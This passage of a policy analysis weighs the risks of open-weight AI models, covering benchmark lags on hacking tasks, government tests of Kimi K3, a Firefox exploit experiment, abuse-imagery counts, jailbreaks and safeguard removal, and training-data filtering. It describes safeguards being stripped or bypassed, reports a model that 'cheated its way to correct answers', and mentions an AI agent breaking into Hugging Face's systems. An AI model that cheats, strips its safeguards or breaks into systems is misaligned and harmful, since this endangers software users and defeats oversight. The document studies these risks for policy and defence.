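| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
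| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Much of the variation in lag comes from the ability each test measures. Open-weight models trail by longer in most hacking estimates than in the general ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test, using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which they trailed by about seven months. An assessor worried about hacking should therefore use a lag estimated for hacking.

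The lag also depends on which open model is tested. AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

Small errors in a score can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI's index gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0. Both scores fall within that margin, so the index can't reliably separate Kimi K2.6 from either model. The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months counting from GPT-5.

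Two other choices can make the lag look shorter than it is. The first is to measure it from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka does this, but points out that laboratories may have reached the same score earlier with private models. The second is to rely on public tests. GLM-5.2 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public programming test than on a private one, so a lag estimated from the public test alone would probably have been too short.

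It is not clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so its later figures show a narrower gap. Epoch AI's general average went the other way, from three months to four. Mozilla's estimate suggests that open models are catching up. It found that the length of task a model can complete doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

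2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast extends two fitted lines well past their data, so it deserves little weight.

A comparison of abilities also leaves out price, which affects how many attempts an attacker can make. AISI estimated that one run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro would usually get less far. On tasks that both models solved every time, the average cost was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro.

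### What the lag gives defenders

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an unrestricted equivalent. AISI describes this lag between closed and open models as preparation time. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before open-weight models with similar abilities arrived. They work for Anthropic, which chose to restrict Mythos's release, but a delay of several months plainly helps if defenders can use the model in the meantime.

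An open-weight developer can give defenders a little more time by delaying the release of its weights. While Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, it gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, Axios reports. The two-week delay may be long enough to repair one program, but not to update every hospital that uses it.

Users are protected from a flaw only after the software maker has written a fix and they have installed it. Suppose defenders need 30 days to find a flaw, the maker needs 45 days to fix it, and most users take another 60 days to install the update, for a total of 135 days. A lag of four months would then leave many users exposed, while a lag of seven months would leave more than two months to spare. Whether the fixes arrive in time could therefore depend on which of AISI's two estimates for GLM-5.2 is more accurate.

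Past lags don't reliably predict the next one. They measure how long open models took to match older closed models, whereas defenders need to know when open models will match today's best. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in December and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337. Nobody can work out from earlier lags alone when an open-weight model will reach 368. AISI similarly warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump that came with Mythos and GPT-5.5.

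### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model before its weights become public, though they may have little time. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

On ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI's earlier audit scored GLM-5.2 slightly lower, so results on this test can shift by a few points. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models was much clearer. The most serious result is being able to run any code on the target, which those models achieved in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 achieved it in none, though its true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7 per cent.

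In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

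UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and deliberately included a route for the attacker, and the test did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. Success there is therefore only weak evidence that the model could attack a well-defended bank.

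The two institutes tested the American models with their surrounding safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it probably understates what Kimi K3 adds for criminals, who cannot simply order the best closed model without its safeguards. They may trick the public version into helping, so the useful baseline is a model that refuses some of the time.

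Because of how Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Even so, the results show that it is dangerous to rely on a general estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind when its weights came out, but on ExploitBench it never achieved the result that the best closed models achieved in about half the tasks.

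### Judging a model by what an adversary could make of it

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 much as its developer supplied it. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, train the model further, give it better tools and retry failed tasks. Further training by Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better than GLM-5.2 at multi-stage attacks. AISI says its results probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

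An open model also has to withstand techniques that people invent after its release, when its developer can no longer withdraw it. The pre-release assessment therefore has to cover a longer period than it would for a closed model.

The assessor must decide how capable an adversary to assume. A state intelligence service could adapt a model well, but it may already have strong models, so a release might add little. A lone criminal may lack the skill and hardware to adapt one. The release probably adds the most capability for groups that could adapt a model but not build one. But skilled people also publish their altered versions, which the lone criminal may be able to download. It is therefore safer to judge a release by what its most capable likely user could turn it into.

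OpenAI appears to have been the first large developer to publish such an exercise alongside an open release. In August 2025, its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that researchers had tried to make its gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of capability in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

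General test scores make the second finding plausible. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scores about 146, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's two comparisons complement each other, because the comparison with existing open models becomes easier to pass as rivals publish stronger ones, while the "High" level does not rise with every release. But OpenAI set that level itself and was judging its own product, and the results reflect only what its researchers managed to do in 2025.

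Few developers publish comparable evidence. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and overlook the particular risks of public weights. They propose four standards for evaluating open-weight models and review 37 model families released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. This doesn't show that the other 36 are dangerous, but it does mean that outsiders usually have to estimate the worst case themselves, after the weights are public.

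### Biological risk

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so biology needs separate evaluation. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. This finding is hard to compare with OpenAI's seemingly less worrying conclusion about gpt-oss, because the two evaluators tested different models almost a year apart and compared them with different closed models.

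A short lag is dangerous only if the closed models ahead have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" level, so an open model that trailed o3 was probably below it too. If a closed model is well above a level like that, an open model a few months behind may already have crossed it. The SaferAI result therefore can't show how much GLM-5.2 adds to biological risk without an absolute measure as well.

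The same lag also helps defenders less in biology than in software, because a browser maker can send users an update within days, while new vaccines and treatments usually take much longer. However, an attack also takes materials and practical skill, so a model may add less risk than its ability to answer questions suggests. Evaluators' results so far support caution about biology more firmly than they support any figure for the added harm.

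### An experiment with unshipped Firefox fixes

The evidence is more concrete for one threat to web browsers. Browser makers often publish a security fix in their code before the update reaches users, and an attacker may be able to learn about the flaw from the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. These attacks could have stolen files from a user who merely visited a malicious web page.

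Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, cost over $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker starting from nothing might have to pay some of these setup costs, but one who obtains a working setup would pay closer to $1,000. The researchers spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded.

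Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, and that its public models could also build some with their safeguards switched off. These figures can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted fixes and Epoch AI's team counted browser versions. The main change was in who could use the ability. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected defenders, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3. No company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

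Defenders can do a good deal about this threat. Ament and colleagues reported a flaw that the attacks on the most recent versions had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues also advise browser makers to keep fixes private until release and to release them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for each attack.

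To estimate how much risk GLM-5.3 itself adds, an assessor would also want results from the same test with earlier open-weight models and with skilled people using ordinary tools. If GLM-5.2 could have built half of the attacks, for example, much of the risk would have existed before August. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall. Their experiment gives good evidence of what an attack costs and how often it works under test conditions, but an assessor needs records of real misuse to estimate how many criminals will try.

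## Misuse and defensive use of open models recorded so far

The best records of real misuse concern sexual images, because people share the images they make and others can find and count them. Criminals who use a model to write malware leave much less evidence of which model they used, if any.

### Sexual abuse imagery of children

*Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that realistically showed child sexual abuse. The IWF is a British charity with legal permission to examine such material. Its newest figures, reported in Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), cover images from the first half of 2026. The table lists them with three other counts. The American count comes from *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), and the count based on children's own reports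 comes from the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

| What was counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated abuse images assessed by the IWF | 4,512 (all of 2025) | 6,310 (first half of 2026) |
| AI-generated abuse videos identified by the IWF | 13 (2024) | 3,443 (2025) |
| Reports involving generative AI to the main US child-protection tip line | 4,700 (2023) | 67,000 (2024) |
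| British children's reports of faked sexual images of themselves | 397 (all of 2025) | 420 (first half of 2026) |

The IWF found 40 per cent more images in six months than in the whole of the previous year, so the average monthly rate was 2.8 times as high. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which it recorded age and gender. It placed 65 per cent of the 2025 AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of criminal videos made without AI.

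None of these counts measures how much material exists. The IWF records only what its analysts find or the public reports, and some of the growth may come from better searching. It says it cannot see much of the material, which is on private devices and encrypted networks. The American reports also cover other offences, such as guides to grooming, and the British children's reports may include images faked with ordinary editing software.

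The evidence that offenders use open models comes mainly from their own discussions. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models their "tool of choice". Its analysts have seen offenders warn one another against hosted services, which might trace them, and some forums ban people who try to use such services for this purpose. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 specialised models, some imitating identified victims of abuse. Casper and colleagues likewise describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making this material. These observations show what offenders prefer, but not what share of the 6,310 images came from open models.

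A closed service would have been less useful to these offenders, who avoid such services because they fear the records kept there. The history of image models also suggests that closed models are less useful for this kind of abuse. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a closed model, with filters on its training data, requests and results. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Its training data came from the web and included pornography and some child abuse images, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch off its filter. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals, but versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for doing so. The two models differed in their training data as well as their openness, so the comparison doesn't show what would have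 happened if Stability AI had filtered the data and then published the weights.

### Deepfakes of adults

The largest count of downloadable deepfake models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their makers on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The researchers also labelled 2,083 deepfake models by hand and found that 96 per cent depicted women. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

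All of these are modified open models, so openness certainly made them possible, but their purpose is less certain. Only 14.5 per cent were tagged "sexy" and well under 1 per cent had a more explicit tag, but Civitai banned sexual portrayals of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for. Nobody can count the images people made with the models, as Hawkins and colleagues also point out, and one download may have produced thousands of images or none.

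Removing the models from one site has limited effect. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and Kamachee and colleagues report that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them elsewhere. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers eight sites up to May 2026 and identifies 23,947 image models advertised for uses that at least one of the sites restricts. Of these, 12 per cent were still available through an archive after the original site had banned them.

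That total includes much that isn't abuse, such as legal pornography and models that imitate copyrighted characters, and it counts each version and copy separately. Only 935 of the models were advertised for making likenesses of real people, far fewer than the 34,439 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. The ban probably explains part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues also searched for keywords that signal a restricted use, which would miss a model that carries only a person's name.

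Legal action may also move the activity rather than end it. In 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, and MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for them, closed at about the same time. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared deepfake sections of three forums with sections for other pornography. Sharing of deepfakes and requests for them rose after the two events. Some of the increase may have come from former users of MrDeepfakes, so it doesn't show that deepfake activity grew overall.

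Closed models can do similar harm quickly. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained a feature that edited photographs of real people on request. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days. According to SpaceDaily, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both estimates include pictures of people in bikinis, so they are not comparable with the IWF's count of images that meet a legal definition of abuse.

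Whether a closed model would have been enough therefore depends on who is misusing it. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate can use any app that permits it, and a feature inside a social network takes less skill to use than a downloaded model. Someone who makes images of child abuse usually wants to leave no record, which favours a downloaded model. Grok's owner could also withdraw the feature from everyone at once, which Stability AI can't do with Stable Diffusion.

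### Cybercrime and fraud

Most documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3 per cent) had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

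A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, influence campaigns and surveillance. CyberScoop (2026) highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. "Disrupted" means that Anthropic stopped the activity on its own service. The attackers may already have got what they wanted, or may have continued with another model.

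In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had built AI into malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. Some of this malware requested new code from Gemini, Google's closed model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). Google can cut off such malware by closing the account it uses, but it could not do this if the attackers ran an open model on their own server.

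By May 2026 Google had also identified the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed had been developed with AI, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a summary by one of Google's analysts (Larsen, 2026). An exploit can contain signs that a model helped to write it without revealing whether the model was open.

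Records of fraud are even weaker. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams and blackmail well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or serious it is. Without that data, nobody can say how many extra scam attempts there are, and an estimate of marginal risk requires that number.

Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This is direct evidence that criminals have such tools, but it does not show how many attacks they have carried out with them.

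The closed-model cases show that criminals can get AI's help without an open model. The safeguards on closed models are also unreliable. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that each worked on many kinds of request for two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For much routine cybercrime, an open model may therefore add little that a closed one couldn't, though it removes the risk of losing the account partway through.

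### Why the record favours open models

Misuse of closed models is easier to count than misuse of open ones, so these reports are not evidence that criminals prefer closed models. Anthropic could count 832 banned accounts because every request passed through its servers. Nobody has an equivalent list for GLM-5.3 or Stable Diffusion, because people who run these models at home don't send their requests to a provider.

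The size of the distortion depends on the chance of detection. Suppose C criminals use closed models and O use open ones, and that investigators detect a fraction c of the first group and o of the second. The ratio of closed to open cases in the record will be

(C/O) × (c/o)

If 1,000 criminals use closed models and 1,000 use open ones, and investigators detect 40 per cent of the first group but 2 per cent of the second, the record will contain 400 closed-model cases and 20 open-model cases. Even if 10,000 criminals used open models, two-thirds of the recorded cases would involve closed ones. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

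Closed providers also probably catch a disproportionate number of careless criminals, because careful ones have more reason to run a model privately. Providers also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic's September report accuses two Chinese developers of open models, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public sees its competitors, but little reason to invent crimes committed with its own product.

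Investigators who work from the victim's side can correct some of this bias, because after a break-in they may find the attacker's tools whichever model produced them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on records from Gemini. Police can examine a seized computer for downloaded models. Companies that host open models could also monitor how they are used, but none of those hosting GLM-5.3 stopped Epoch AI's researchers from building attacks on Firefox.

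The IWF's figures have less of this bias because the foundation counts images wherever they appear and doesn't depend on a provider's logs. This may be one reason open models feature much more prominently in the evidence on image abuse than in the evidence on hacking.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known defensive use of an open model was in Hugging Face's response to the OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. After American commercial models refused to examine some of the malicious code, the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which The Next Web identifies as GLM-5.2.

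A commercial model has difficulty telling a victim from an attacker, because a victim trying to remove code and an attacker trying to improve it may both paste it in and ask what it does. GLM-5.2 seldom refused technical work on attacks, which made it more useful to Hugging Face but also worried its auditors.

A closed developer can also help defenders by checking in advance who its customers are and relaxing restrictions for those it approves, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos. But this helps only those approved before the attack begins. A small company that discovers a break-in at night can download an open model immediately, provided it has the hardware and someone who knows how to run it.

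Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues from such cases that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

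Each of them is right about some defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can put an unfamiliar model to work during an emergency. A software maker can use an open model to find a flaw and then send every customer the fix. Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares for finding flaws in code. A hospital benefits only after it installs the update, and it may have to keep old equipment running in the meantime.

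Speed matters most once a flaw becomes public. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from published Firefox fixes. Mozilla can reduce that danger by changing when it publishes its fixes. Papadatos's hospital has no comparable remedy, so his argument is strongest for organisations that depend on other people's software and update it slowly.

In one incident, an open model helped defenders when closed ones refused, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens or whether open models help defence more than misuse. Public records omit benefits of open models as well as harms, because a company that repels an attack with a model on its own servers leaves as little public trace as a criminal who uses one.

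Delangue's argument is also weak when applied to image abuse. A software maker can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, but a woman whose face appears in a deepfake model has no similar way to protect herself. She can only try to get the images and models taken down, and copies of both tend to survive.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No publicly known catastrophic attack has depended on an open model. The Harvard Belfer Center study *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) treats a major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind as credible but yet to happen. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur.

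The lack of a known case so far is weak evidence that the danger is small, because the period of observation is so short. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5 per cent of the time is about

λ = 3/T

GLM-5.3's weights have been public for about three months. Three months without a catastrophe would be compatible with a rate of up to 12 a year. Nobody expects that many, so such a short period can rule out very little. If the rate were one catastrophe every ten years, a year would pass without one 90 per cent of the time. Someone who began the year thinking that rate and a rate of zero equally likely should, after a year without a catastrophe, lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 47.5 per cent.

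The formula also holds only if the danger stays constant. Earlier years provide little evidence about models with new capabilities, and an attack may take months to prepare after a capable model appears.

Other evidence is concerning but does not show that open models have caused such harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic reports disrupting biological misuse on its own service, so some people have at least tried to misuse a closed model in this field. Neither report shows whether anyone has tried this with an open model, or whether such an attempt could have succeeded.

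Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma is worse for open models because governments can't recall the weights after a first catastrophe.

The history of image abuse is no reason to expect a timely warning about biological weapons. Misuse of Stable Diffusion became visible within months because its users shared what they made, whereas a group trying to build a biological weapon would keep its work secret. The record would probably contain nothing about such a group, whether it had given up after a year with a downloaded model or was still working.

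## Protections and release methods that still work once weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't filter or monitor the copies other people run, and those people can undo the model's trained refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them slow and expensive. Developers therefore have to rely on what they do before release, and on defences that work whichever model a criminal uses.

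### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals exposes only information the model learned in training, so a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times better than models protected after the main training. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks.

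The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, but it removed many harmless documents. This is hard to avoid when dangerous documents are rare. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a billion documents, it would remove 99,000 of the 100,000 dangerous ones, along with about 10 million harmless ones. Losing 1 per cent of all text may hardly matter to most users, but it could matter to vaccine researchers, because the documents a filter wrongly removes are likely to be about biology.

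OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter. Model size may matter too. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody yet knows whether larger models need more thorough filtering. A developer may not discover that its filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start the training again.

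Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. It has done less to prevent general tendencies, such as producing toxic language, or to remove narrow scientific topics. Hacking is a particularly awkward case because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

People can also supply the missing knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a web search. Filtering therefore does little to stop an expert who already has the right documents, though a novice would first have to find them and recognise that they were the right ones.

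The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes data filtering and curation as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. This is not fully independent support for *Deep Ignorance*, because Casper, one of that paper's co-authors, was also a lead writer of the statement. The gpt-oss result is a reason to test each filtered model rather than assume the filtering worked.

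### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model and published a comparison with an unfiltered version. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

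Moonshot then ran an unpublished in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3 per cent. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

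An attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more often. If attempts were independent, the released model's chance of success on a single attempt would be

1 − (1 − 0.81)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

At least one of five attempts would then succeed about 94 per cent of the time, a higher rate than the unfiltered version reached with three. Extra attempts would help less in practice, because tasks vary in difficulty and a model that fails one three times will probably fail it again.

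The filtering looks more useful when Kimi K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without filtering, but scored slightly lower with it. Moonshot says it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit is relative, so it rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model, and it could eventually permit the open release of a model with any level of hacking ability.

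Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, but Moonshot has not released the unfiltered version, so outsiders can't check the 9.5-point difference. The comparison also doesn't show how easily someone could train the missing skill back in. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had never seen most of the dangerous material, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3, which could already hack. Even so, few developers have published such a comparison, and Maier suggests that others could be asked for one.

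### Training a model to resist alteration

A developer that can't leave a skill out of a model may try to make the safeguards around it harder to remove. Tamper-resistant training adjusts the weights so that removing the safeguards takes work closer to retraining the whole model than to brief fine-tuning. Unlearning, a related method, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

Evaluators have good reasons not to rely on either yet. Tse and colleagues cite research in which unlearning hid knowledge instead of erasing it, and very little further training brought it back. A capable model can also relearn the forgotten knowledge from its prompt. Some of developers' tests of these defences have made them look more durable than they are.

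Even a safeguard that is expensive to remove may work only until someone removes it and shares the altered model. Suppose that stripping a model's safeguards cost $1 million. If one group paid for the work and shared the result with 10,000 people, the cost would be $100 per person, and most of those people would need no special skill. Tamper resistance would delay the first altered copy, which could help if defenders used the time, but it would do little once that copy was in circulation.

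Two other ideas are still at an early stage. Developers could train a model so that certain skills sit in separate modules, then leave those modules out of the release, but researchers have shown this only in small models. They could also encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised unlocking step. Nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model, and it would let the keyholder control who can use the model, which open weights are supposed to prevent. For example, a company could refuse to unlock a model used by a hospital on another continent.

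### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws for defenders, so it did not try to filter hacking out of the model. The model's ability to build attacks grew more than Z.ai had planned. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks and gave access in stages.

Z.ai gave the model to a group of launch partners first, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. It reserved the most sensitive security functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. It had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and on its own service it screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Of these protections, only the trained refusals came with downloaded copies. Axios notes that Z.ai had acknowledged it could not control how people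 modified or used the model.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights. The length of the delay was less unusual. Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launch and published Kimi K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

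A delay can give outsiders time to test a model while the developer can still change its mind. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in the gap before its release, but completed only some of their tests. Two weeks is too short for a full audit like the one CAISI finished 22 days after GLM-5.2's release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights became public. Z.ai's partners may have given it useful advice in private, but the public had no independent assessment before the release became irreversible.

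Later audits supported Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3's abilities. The company had reported a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The safeguards that Z.ai had spent the two weeks strengthening failed in testing. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular ran the released weights through 13 simulated attacks and saw no refusals. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, had already got past the safeguards most of the time with simple techniques.

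Defenders can also use a delay to repair software. Z.ai says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, or about nine per project. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, repeats the figure. Many open-source projects are maintained by volunteers, and two weeks is not long for them to confirm nine reports, write the fixes and persuade users to install them. UK AISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A two-week delay adds roughly 7 to 11 per cent to the time that gap gives defenders to prepare.

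### What others can do after release

Many people who use a large open model rely on a company to host it, and that company can still check customers and block abuse. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a business that sells access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. This licence clause covers the largest cloud companies, which probably already have the best security teams, but not smaller hosts or people who run the model privately. A review of all hosts would be more useful, given that none of the hosts in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment blocked the work.

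Sites that distribute weights can remove dangerous copies and require an account for some downloads. But people who upload a modified model don't reliably carry over the original's restrictions on use. One site can also do little alone, since deepfake models reappeared elsewhere after Civitai banned them.

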